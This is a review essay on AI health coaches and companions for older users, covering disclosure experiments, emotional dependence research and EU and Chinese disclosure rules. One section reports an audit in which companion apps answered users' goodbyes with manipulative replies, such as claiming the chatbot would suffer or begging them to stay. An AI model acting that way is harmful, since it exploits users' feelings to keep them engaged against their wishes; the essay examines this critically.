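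The result also contradicts the earlier studies less than it seems to. Participants wrote more words to Sam but expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, to D12, and people in those studies also showed more emotion to a supposed machine. Length is a poor measure of confiding, because a short sentence like "I've started drinking in the afternoons" tells a coach more than a page about the garden.

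The third experiment used a much more sensitive question. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants imagined the question coming from a doctor in the room, a doctor typing on a computer, or a chatbot, and rated how willing they would be to reveal private information. Average willingness was 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor at a computer and 3.85 for the chatbot.

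People were significantly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in the doctor in the room, which the paper's abstract describes as a difference between chatbots and humans. The difference between the chatbot and the typing doctor was not significant (*p* = 0.15), and this is the comparison that bears on disclosure, because both groups saw the same written conversation with a different name and icon. The label also seems to have worked badly. When asked whether they had been chatting with a machine, people in the typing-doctor group averaged 5.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. Many of them evidently thought the doctor was a program, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of believing that one is talking to a human rather than a machine. It does suggest that people would rather discuss hearing voices face to face than by text.

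Even so, people probably confide more in machines in some situations and less in others. A person usually confides when she expects to gain more from it than she fears losing. She may fear being judged, or fear what will happen to the information afterwards. Learning that the listener is a machine should reduce her fear of being judged, but it could increase her fear of a leak if she imagines her words stored on a company's server. It could also reduce what she hopes to gain, because a program may be unable to do anything about her problem.

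In Lucas and colleagues' interviews, fear of judgement may have been the main obstacle, so removing the human listener helped. Sam and D12 asked personal but fairly neutral questions, so participants had little to be ashamed of and the machine had no great advantage. Ordinary politeness towards a research assistant may have produced the longer answers. Admitting to hallucinations, however, can lead to a diagnosis, a medical record and treatment, so people may well want a listener who is accountable for what happens next. Alsaad and colleagues similarly suggest that people hold back from medical chatbots because of doubts about accountability, privacy and authenticity.

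This explanation fits the results, but it would be more convincing if researchers had used it to predict them. They could test it by varying the topic, the label and the stated privacy rules separately, and by asking people about their own lives instead of an imagined consultation. If the explanation is right, disclosure may change what the widow confides more than how much she confides. She might find it easier to admit skipping her tablets to a coach she knows is a machine, but harder to tell it that she no longer wants to live, because she would want somebody to come to her.

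### What people say they will do

*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether disclosure changes health behaviour. In it, 650 American adults imagined that they were getting a dental implant, then watched a video with the same aftercare instructions. The speaker was a real woman, a lifelike AI avatar or a cartoon-like one, and some of those who saw an avatar learned beforehand that AI had generated the video. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist.

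The real woman scored about 6.5 on both questions. The table shows how much each avatar's score differed from hers, with an asterisk where the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Speaker | Follow the instructions | Return to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike avatar, AI not disclosed | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Lifelike avatar, AI disclosed | −0.16 | −0.31* |
| Cartoon-like avatar, AI not disclosed | −0.26* | −0.51* |
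| Cartoon-like avatar, AI disclosed | −0.10 | −0.32* |

Benadof and colleagues conclude that disclosure did not affect people's intention to follow the instructions but made them less likely to return to the dentist. The second conclusion is weakly supported, because they compared each avatar with the real woman and did not directly compare people who knew about the AI with those who didn't. For the lifelike avatar, disclosure lowered the intention to return by about 0.16 points, but going by the published standard errors, this difference could easily be chance. For the cartoon-like avatar, people who knew about the AI were slightly more willing to return. Perhaps a crude cartoon looks less like a cheap choice by the dentist once viewers know it is AI, but this difference could also be chance.

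Disclosure could still plausibly reduce patients' goodwill towards the clinic. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic than one described without any mention of AI. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 even when the doctor used AI only for administration. So the widow might follow her coach's advice but think slightly less of the surgery that assigned it to her. That would give the surgery a reason not to disclose, but it would not harm her health unless she stopped going.

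Intentions are a weak guide to behaviour, especially when nearly everyone rates theirs close to the maximum. *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) measured behaviour, though outside health care. A chatbot tried to persuade 790 people to donate to charity, and the researchers either disclosed or hid that it was a bot. Donations did not clearly depend on the stated identity, but they did depend on whether people believed they were talking to a bot. When the researchers excluded everyone who had doubted the stated identity, disclosure lowered the chance of a donation. This result needs some caution, because suspicious people may differ in generosity from trusting ones, and excluding them can make the two groups less comparable.

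As with felt empathy, a notice may do little if users already know what they are talking to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed policy issues with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Of those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Telling users that the chatbot intended to persuade them, which they did not already know, had more effect and made it less persuasive. A health coach is almost by definition trying to persuade its user, though the user usually shares its aim.

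### Does a more empathic coach get people moving?

If disclosure makes the widow feel less understood, she will walk less only if feeling understood was helping her to walk. Some researchers have varied how empathic a coach is to study whether feeling understood changes behaviour. They did not vary disclosure, so their results are only indirect evidence of its effects.

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025), 13 people used three versions of a GPT-4o exercise coach on WhatsApp over six weeks. The researchers instructed one version not to be empathetic and left another at the model's default level of empathy. The third checked messages for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and replied roughly as a health professional would. In each regular session, the coach asked users how they had been, whether they had done the planned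 activity, and how they had felt while doing it.

Participants struggled to tell the versions apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But the more empathic versions were associated with larger average increases in steps and faster growth in people's intention to follow the advice. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy can influence people without their noticing it.

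If a coach's empathy works even on people who can't identify it, the case for concealment is weaker. Users who know the coach is artificial might rate its empathy lower without walking less, so the company could keep the empathic wording and disclose that the coach is a machine.

Thirteen people are far too few to establish this, however. If one of them walked 6,500 more steps a day for an unrelated reason, such as getting a dog, the group's average would rise by 500. Participants also reported their own step counts in questionnaires. The study found that fewer people dropped out if they started with the most empathic version, but only a few can have started with each version. The results justify running a larger trial, but they support very little beyond that.

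A French experiment is more relevant to the widow because its participants were closer to her in age. In *A virtual coach with more or less empathy*, Chauvin, Clavel and colleagues (2023) recruited 48 people aged 50 or over, with an average age of 64, who felt they were not active enough. Sixteen of them talked to Jean, an animated character who looked like an athletic man of about 60. He followed the principles of motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them. Jean summarised what users told him, looked sorry when they expressed fear, and asked permission before moving on. Another sixteen met a pushier Jean, who smiled more broadly, allowed only positive answers and did not let them leave early. The rest used a website with the same information.

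Each person had one session and reported their physical activity again about a month later. The gentle and pushy Jeans did not differ significantly in perceived empathy (3.88 and 3.70 out of 5, respectively), trust, or effect on activity. The abstract sounds more positive because it reports that the gentle Jean significantly raised users' confidence that they could overcome obstacles. That result compares his users before and after the session, and their change was not significantly larger than the change in the pushy Jean's group.

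All three groups, including the website group, reported more activity on average. Half of those who provided usable data reported an increase equivalent to at least 90 minutes of moderate exercise a week, but only eight people said they had begun a new activity they had planned. With groups of sixteen, the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference between the two Jeans. The two may also have been too alike to produce one, since users barely noticed that the gentle Jean was more empathic. The sociable version of Laura, the exercise adviser from MIT, had not clearly increased exercise either.

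Obviously artificial coaches can still work. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials of older exercise chatbots, which found that the chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day. A 2025 trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues, summarised in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, referred 368 adults at risk of diabetes to either an AI programme or human lifestyle coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met targets for weight, activity or blood sugar. Unlike Barger's trial, this one was designed to show that the AI was not much worse than human coaches, and it ruled out a shortfall of more than about 8 percentage points. According to *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, 93% of the AI group started their programme and 64% completed it, compared with 83% and 50% of the human-coached group.

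The two programmes differed in much more than the label. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* describes the AI programme as an app with a connected scale, lessons, personalised recommendations and notifications, while the human coaches held scheduled sessions. The trial therefore cannot show whether people would have done even better if they had believed that a person was sending the notifications. It does show that a health service can get about the same results from an automated programme as from human coaching, without pretending that the programme is human.

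### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly varied whether people using a health coach knew it was a machine and then measured how much they walked or whether they took their medicine. The argument that disclosure harms health depends on how that knowledge affects behaviour. Researchers have tested the label's effect on trust and felt empathy, mostly with single messages, and the effect of a coach's empathy on exercise, mostly with very few people. Combining the two gives only a rough guess at how disclosure affects health behaviour.

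Suppose the label lowers the widow's trust by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of trust lost reduces walking by 0.3 standard deviations. Disclosure would then reduce her walking by 0.09 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of daily steps is about 3,000, she would take 270 fewer steps a day, which is about three minutes of walking. Only the first figure, the drop in trust, resembles anything that researchers have measured. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from greater openness. If she tells a coach she knows is a machine that her knee hurts, and it suggests swimming instead, she could end up exercising more.

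Researchers could test the effect of disclosure directly without lying to anyone. Participants could agree at the start that their coach might be a person or a program, and that they might not learn which until the end. Some would get a real person and some a program, and the researchers would tell a random half of each group which one they had. Everyone would wear a step counter for a couple of months. But the trial would need nearly 3,900 people, about 300 times as many as Li and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations.

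## Do older users become emotionally dependent on artificial companions?

Some older users probably do become emotionally dependent on artificial companions. Experiments on disclosure usually end within minutes or weeks, but a widow might talk to her health coach every evening for years. She may grow fond of it, and she may also become unable to cope with a bad evening without it. Nobody knows how many users become dependent in this way, because researchers who study companions for older people have mostly measured loneliness instead.

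### Use, attachment and dependence

Neither frequent use nor attachment, an emotional bond with the coach, is in itself a sign of dependence. A widow who talks to her coach for an hour a day may simply enjoy it. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four established signs of attachment: wanting to be close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. He finds all four among users of companion apps, though the evidence for the last is thin. He also thinks that attachment can be good for people. For example, the widow might go for her walk partly because she looks forward to telling the coach about it.

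Emotional dependence means relying on the coach to manage one's feelings, and either becoming distressed when it is unavailable or being unable to control one's use of it. Distress at separation is also a sign of attachment, so the widow could miss her coach during a week-long outage without being dependent on it. It would be more worrying if she had no other way to calm herself, or if she wanted to stop talking to it and couldn't.

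*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "emotional reliance" for turning to an AI for emotional support, and "overreliance" when this is compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or reduces the person's autonomy. It treats relational harm separately, as the bad consequences of the relationship, such as distress that the AI causes or the loss of human company. A person can therefore rely too much on a chatbot without visible harm, or be upset by one they hardly rely on.

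To apply this to real conversations, they defined 14 behaviours related to overreliance and looked for them in 114 chat histories that Character.AI and Replika users had donated. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and a visible harm in 10.5%. The two most common behaviours were fairly mild: users talked about their private lives, and they treated the AI as a companion with experiences of its own. The widow would show the first by telling her coach about her husband's death, which a good coach would want to know. Only five histories contained a remark that the user no longer needed to talk to other people, and only one showed a user returning compulsively.

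Heavy reliance was concentrated in a few people, with five histories containing 61% of all the user messages that showed any of the behaviours. But these data are weak evidence about older users, because the donors' average age was about 33. Many histories were also too short to show a habit forming. Half of the donors whose chats had usable dates had histories spanning less than about two and a half hours.

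### Why might later life raise the risk?

According to De Freitas, people are more likely to become attached to something other than a person when those close to them do not reliably provide security. Older users may have fewer people left to provide it. The person they confided in most may have died, and reduced mobility makes it harder to find another. Those with a small social network may have nobody to call in the evening. Cognitive decline could add to the risk if a user forgets that the coach is a program or that she spoke to it an hour ago.

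De Freitas also points out that older people who have lost family or pets may have nobody left to look after. A companion that appears to need them could be particularly hard to leave. This idea is plausible, but researchers have yet to test it properly in older people.

Age alone is a poor guide to who faces these risks. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. About 16% lived alone, 17% had some difficulty with daily activities, 18% had been bereaved in the past year, and 23% had few relatives or friends to confide in or ask for help. The survey left out care-home residents and people who could not answer a questionnaire, so it probably understates these problems. Even so, a company that treated everyone over 60 as vulnerable would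 be wrong about many of them and would overlook younger people at risk, such as a recently widowed man of 45. De Freitas also considers adolescents especially vulnerable.

### The Guangzhou survey

Chen and colleagues recruited people through six community health centres and the neighbourhoods they served, between March and May 2026. They counted 168 respondents as companionship users because these people had talked to an AI in the past three months for company or reassurance, to share everyday experiences or to express emotions. The other 259 had used no conversational AI, or only for practical purposes such as looking things up. Most of the users (84%) talked to Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so the survey is not mainly about apps designed as companions.

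Respondents answered three questions about loneliness (total score 3 to 9) and six about their human ties (total score 0 to 30). On average, users had fewer human ties than non-users but were less lonely (5.01 against 5.87). The gap widened when the researchers adjusted for health, education, household, human ties and confidence with smartphones. The adjusted gap was largest among people with few ties.

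| Score for human ties | Loneliness of non-users | Loneliness of users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 (median) | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Chen and colleagues then measured emotional dependence among the 168 users by asking how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with four statements: that they relied on talking with AI to calm themselves when upset, felt unsettled when their usual app was unavailable, found it hard to stop or limit the conversations, and found it hard to manage their emotions without them. Each user's dependence score was the average of the four answers.

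The average score was 2.69, slightly below the middle of the scale. The researchers wrote the four statements for this survey and have not yet validated them as a scale. They also set no score above which a user counts as dependent, so the survey cannot show what share of older users is dependent. Averaging the answers can also hide a problem. A user who strongly agrees that she cannot limit her conversations, but strongly disagrees with the other three statements, scores only 2.

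Among users with similar human ties, circumstances and frequency of use, each additional point of dependence was associated with about 0.75 points more loneliness. Among equally dependent users, frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness. A clinic that monitored only how many minutes the widow spent with her coach could therefore miss her dependence on it.

The finding that users were less lonely than non-users is compatible with the finding that more dependent users were lonelier, because the first compares the averages of two groups and the second compares people within one of them. Users averaged 2.69 for dependence and 5.01 for loneliness, while non-users averaged 5.87 for loneliness. If loneliness rises by 0.75 for each point of dependence, a user with a dependence score of 1.69 would have a loneliness score of about 4.3, and one with a dependence score of 4.69 would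 have a loneliness score of about 6.5. So most users could be less lonely than the typical non-user, while a highly dependent minority were lonelier. This calculation is rough because it combines unadjusted averages with an adjusted slope.

Neither finding shows whether talking to a chatbot made anyone more or less lonely, because everyone answered the questions only once. People who were already less lonely may have been more willing to try a chatbot. Users were also better educated and more confident with smartphones, and although the researchers adjusted for this, they had no measure of earlier loneliness. Someone who gave up on a chatbot four months earlier because it felt hollow would have counted as a non-user, which would make the remaining users look better off. One of the loneliness questions also asked about lacking companionship, and a widow who talks to Doubao every night may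 say that she has companionship while missing human company as much as ever.

Loneliness may also lead people to rely more on a chatbot, or relying on it may keep them from other people, or both could happen in turn. Grief or depression could also cause both dependence and loneliness. Recently bereaved users were about 1.1 points lonelier than other users with similar dependence scores, so a widow's loneliness may be due much more to her husband's death than to her coach.

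The larger gap among people with few ties may mean that a chatbot helps most when there is nobody else to talk to. But people with many ties were less lonely to begin with, so there was less room for their scores to differ. Chen and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time, and for trials, to distinguish between these explanations.

### Trials in the general population

Two trials followed chatbot users for several weeks, but most of their participants were much younger than the widow. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a text version or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

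People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so people who became lonelier during the trial may have talked more as a result. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show how people would have fared without one. The effects were small, and typical use was about five minutes a day.

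Older participants tended to end the trial slightly more dependent than younger ones. This analysis was exploratory, and because the average age was 40, it mostly compared younger adults with middle-aged ones. Another exploratory result was that people who felt that the chatbot shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it, while those who felt that it recognised their distress and was concerned tended to socialise more. They answered these questions at the end, so their dependence may have shaped how they saw the chatbot. If the pattern holds, a coach that says "I know how that feels" may carry more risk than one that shows it has understood why the widow stopped walking.

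The other trial had a group that did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults (average age 34) to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task affected their relationships.

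Within the Replika group, people who had wanted company more at the start attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, such as consciousness and feelings. People who attributed more of these qualities to it reported that it had larger effects on their relationships, usually for the better. In the researchers' statistical model, this anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting social effects. The researchers did not vary anthropomorphism, so this does not establish that it caused the effects. Anthropomorphism also had no significant relationship with a separate measure of social health, so some people may have misjudged how much the chatbot had changed their social lives.

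Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether psychologically vulnerable people reported larger effects, and found no significant difference. With only 31 people in the vulnerable group, they could easily have missed one. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 people in the word-game group. This is some reassurance that ordinary people do not quickly become dependent on a companion chatbot assigned by researchers. It is less reassuring about lonely people who seek one out, and a trial this small would probably miss a rare but serious problem.

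The paper also describes a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which people who regularly had social and emotional conversations with chatbots became more attached to them but not more dependent on them. This is a good reason to measure attachment and dependence separately.

### Companions built for older people

Studies of companions designed for older people have more suitable participants but tend to be small. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, 30 with an AI care robot and 30 without. Changes in loneliness, social isolation and depression differed significantly between the two groups, in favour of the robot. In interviews, people mentioned the robot's company, a restored daily routine and more confidence in their own abilities. The routine could matter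 as much as the company. If so, a coach might help the widow by getting her up at eight, even if she didn't feel that it cared about her.

Results for other systems vary. In an eight-week experiment with 110 older people living alone, a chatbot intended to help prevent dementia had no significant effect on isolation. In a three-month study of 120 older people living alone, loneliness and anxiety fell among users of a voice chatbot. Zhang and Qin list loneliness, depression and quality of life among the outcomes of these studies, but not emotional dependence. A robot could improve all of these on average while a few people still became unable to cope without it.

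Hyodol is a South Korean companion robot in the form of a soft doll about 20 inches tall. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes it as designed to simulate a grandchild. It reminds people to take their medicine, then asks them to hold its hand. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that it also asks about their mood, pain and sleep, and shares what it records with guardians and local welfare centres. Users often compare it to a friend or grandchild.

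One study in Zhang and Qin's review grouped Hyodol's users by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but the changes were not statistically significant. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites more favourable studies, which link Hyodol to fewer depressive symptoms and better use of medicines. Hyodol seems well designed to create attachment, and part of its appeal may be that it gives people someone to look after. A woman who takes her tablets so that her "grandchild" will hold her hand benefits from the tablets, but the same attachment harms her if she stays at home to avoid leaving the robot alone.

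ElliQ, a talking desktop robot sold in the United States, starts conversations, asks users about their health, plays games and encourages them to contact their families. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites a study of 173 people who used ElliQ for 30 days, in which 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it. This figure is self-reported and cannot show how lonely they would have been without the robot. Other users found it intrusive or patronising when the robot started conversations, and they are presumably unlikely to become dependent on it.

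The source of the evidence also matters. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* reports that Intuition Robotics, which makes the robot, raised venture funding for purposes including "evidence generation" and commercial deployment. A company may study its own product carefully but has little commercial reason to look for users who can no longer manage without it. An independent trial that measured dependence as well as loneliness would be more informative than another satisfaction survey.

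There is still little independent research. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a systematic review, describes only one study of an AI voice assistant and four of robots. All five reported less loneliness, but one was a case study and another relied on interviews.

### When someone takes the companion away

Removing a companion can show how much it meant to its users. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 robots that researchers placed in five Canadian care homes for use with residents who had dementia. After the researchers withdrew the robots, one resident said, "I have a friend and he left." Another, who had also enjoyed the robot, was unconcerned because he could still ring his family on his bedside phone.

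These were telepresence robots, video screens on wheels that relatives steered from home to see and talk to the residents. The grieving resident said she had liked "seeing people through him", so losing the robot also meant losing some human contact. Her sadness is therefore weak evidence about dependence on artificial company. The second resident's reaction suggests that losing a companion is easier to bear when there is another way to reach the same people.

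Users of purely artificial companions can grieve as well. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate closed. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, though less than losing a pet. Neither study focused on older people.

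Grief over losing an artificial companion shows that a user was attached to it, but it doesn't prove dependence, just as mourning a friend doesn't. Such grief still matters for health coaching, because publicly funded coaches such as EMPATHIC's often come from temporary projects. A clinic should think about how the project will end before encouraging a recently widowed woman to become attached to a companion she may also lose.

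### Companions that resist a goodbye

A company can also make a companion harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an audit of six companion apps. A language model posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and judged whether they were emotionally manipulative.

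Five of the six apps gave manipulative replies to some goodbyes. PolyBuzz did so 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at a secret, claimed that the chatbot would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five apps. Including the sixth, Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies, lowers the average to 31%.

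Flourish is a wellness app, which makes it more like a health coach than the others are. It also sold no premium extras at the time, so its makers may have had less reason to keep people talking. One app is not enough to tell which difference mattered. But a health coach that earned a commission on sales, as the EMPATHIC business plan proposed, would have a financial reason to prolong conversations even though its purpose was health.

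De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell, 42 seconds if Jessie said "I exist solely for you" and begged them not to leave, and 98 seconds if it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that Jessie was an AI, so knowing this did not cancel the effect.

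People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and the analysis found no sign that enjoyment or guilt kept them there. Among those who sent further messages after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one person who reassured a pleading Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

A delay of a minute or so is not dependence, but someone who already finds it difficult to end her conversations is likely to find it harder if the coach objects. De Freitas argues that these appeals exploit people's wish to care for others, and predicts that they will work better on users who are already attached. Guilt had no effect in this experiment, which gives his theory little support so far. However, a widow who has talked to the same coach since her husband's funeral might feel more guilt about leaving than someone who met a chatbot 15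 minutes ago.

### Is artificial company better than none?

Supporters of artificial companions can reply that people depend on spouses and friends too, and that some dependence may be acceptable if the alternative is isolation. The Guangzhou survey partly supports this argument, because the difference between users and non-users was largest among people with few human ties. De Freitas also describes experiments, not specifically with older people, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, but the benefit did not grow over a week of daily use. If relief lasts only as long as the conversation, a lonely person has a reason to keep going back and could become dependent.

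In another study that De Freitas cites, texting every day with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped. A health service that can afford a befriending scheme should therefore compare the coach with that scheme as well as with no company.

Critics worry that artificial company will displace human care. This could happen if users themselves stop seeking people out, but the evidence is mixed. Fang and colleagues found that heavier chatbot users socialised less. After one and two weeks, though not after three, Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than participants who played word games. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek people out, or it may have left them wanting something it could not provide. Zhang and Qin summarise interviews with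 18 older people whose children had left home, some of whom described using chatbots to reconnect with other people.

Displacement could also begin with families or health services, even if the widow wants human company as much as ever. Hung and colleagues say that the telepresence robots could reduce how often relatives visited in person or needed to. South Korea subsidises care technologies such as Hyodol partly because it is short of care workers. A robot may be a sensible response to a shortage, but it can also make the shortage easier to tolerate. *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants* (Singh and Martin-Hammond, 2026) reports on workshops with nine older people and family caregivers. Participants welcomed the idea of companionship from a voice assistant but doubted that an assistant alone could meet the needs of someone receiving care.

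Loneliness scores may not reveal this kind of displacement. If the widow's daughter rang less often because of the coach, the widow might come to rely on the coach for most of her conversation while her score stayed the same. She and her daughter might not notice until the service closed.

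## What does the law require users to be told?

New York (since November 2025), China (since July 2026) and the European Union (since August 2026) generally require companies that offer conversational, sympathetic programs to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The rules differ in who must disclose, when, how often, and what allowance they make for older or impaired users. Suppose the widow is 74 and her coach talks to her through a loudspeaker about exercise and her grief. The table shows how four sets of rules would treat her coach if they cover it.

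| | European Union | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | The company or body offering the coach under its own name | The service provider | The operator | The operator |
| When | By the first interaction at the latest | No set moment | At the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough | No set moment, and only if a reasonable person would be misled |
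| How often after that | No fixed interval, but officials expect reminders for older users | Again if she shows signs of dependence | Every three hours in a continuing conversation | No reminders for adults |
| Older or impaired users | The notice must suit their age and disabilities | Guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt help | No special rule | No special rule |

### The European Union

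Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems to inform people that they are dealing with AI. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. If a clinic buys a finished coach, the company that made it has this duty, but a clinic that commissions a coach and launches it under its own name has the duty itself.

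*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July but did not postpone this duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period is for the machine-readable marking of AI output.

The European Commission interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. It thinks one prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough. But it considers reminders "likely to be necessary" in riskier contexts, including when a system deals with older people, gives health advice, talks to people in distress or invites emotional attachment. The widow's coach does all four. The Commission sets no interval for reminders but also asks for a notice at the start of each session, so a cautious company would have the coach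 identify itself every evening. The coach must also tell her what it is whenever she asks, or when her remarks suggest she thinks it is a person.

For a voice system, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can help people with poor sight but is not enough on its own. A clause in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant" alone, and a technical remark that the system uses a language model are also not enough. By the same reasoning, "I'm your virtual coach" would probably not be enough.

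If the coach also works out the widow's mood from her voice, as the EMPATHIC team's system was meant to, Article 50(3) separately requires whoever uses the system professionally, here possibly the clinic, to tell her that emotion recognition is operating. The Commission says they need not explain its purpose.

The Commission does not count rule-based automatic replies as AI, so a coach that only sends fixed messages might fall outside the Act. A coach that runs on a language model clearly falls within it.

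The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### An average person and a vulnerable public

A provider can omit the notice if the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the "average consumer". This standard is awkward for a health coach because the users who most need a notice are the least like the average user. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of a coach's 100 users recognise its synthetic voice at once, while the other five, who have dementia or poor hearing, think a nurse is speaking. The company could argue that it doesn't have to notify anyone, because the average user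 recognises the voice as artificial.

The Commission has two answers to this. It first tells providers to consider an average member of the audience their system is likely to reach, and to assume less knowledge and attention if that audience includes older people, minors or people with disabilities. This lowers the standard but doesn't solve the problem, since the average user in the example still recognises the voice. The Commission then goes further and says a provider cannot rely on the exception at all if the system is open to the public and that public includes vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with AI. It says the exception does not cover a lifelike robotic pet but does cover a coding assistant open only to professional developers.

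The second answer protects the five confused users, but it is hard to derive from a test about an average person, because it makes the result depend on the least informed users. The Commission can cite recital 132, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. But the recital is most naturally read as guidance on how to word a notice, and it leaves some doubt about when a notice is due. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a narrower view. Even so, a company offering a coach for people over 70 would be foolish to rely on the exception just to avoid a five-second announcement.

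The guidelines also treat "the elderly" as a single vulnerable group, although age alone is a poor guide to who is at risk. This matters little for a short notice at the start, which is little burden, but repeated reminders could be annoying or patronising to older people who don't need them.

Consumer law may require disclosure even where the AI is obvious. The Commission mentions "a virtual coaching service" as an example of a product whose use of AI may be an essential characteristic, and the seller must explain essential characteristics before the customer is bound by a contract. But if the widow's daughter takes out the subscription, the seller will explain this to the daughter, and the widow will still depend on what the coach tells her.

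### Research and human operators

The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, which would be pointless if the AI had to identify itself. Research ethics and data-protection law still apply. The exclusion ends when someone also offers the same system for another purpose, so a company could not give paying customers an unlabelled coach on the grounds that it was studying the results. Testing a future product under real-world conditions does not automatically qualify for the exclusion.

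Article 50(1) also covers only direct interaction with an AI. If a person properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it as her own, the Commission does not require a label. By that standard, Koko would probably not have needed to label its messages in Europe. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human intervention does not remove the duty to disclose, so the company would still have that duty even if a nurse could in theory read the widow's conversations.

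### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and communication style, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules exclude customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research if these involve no such interaction.

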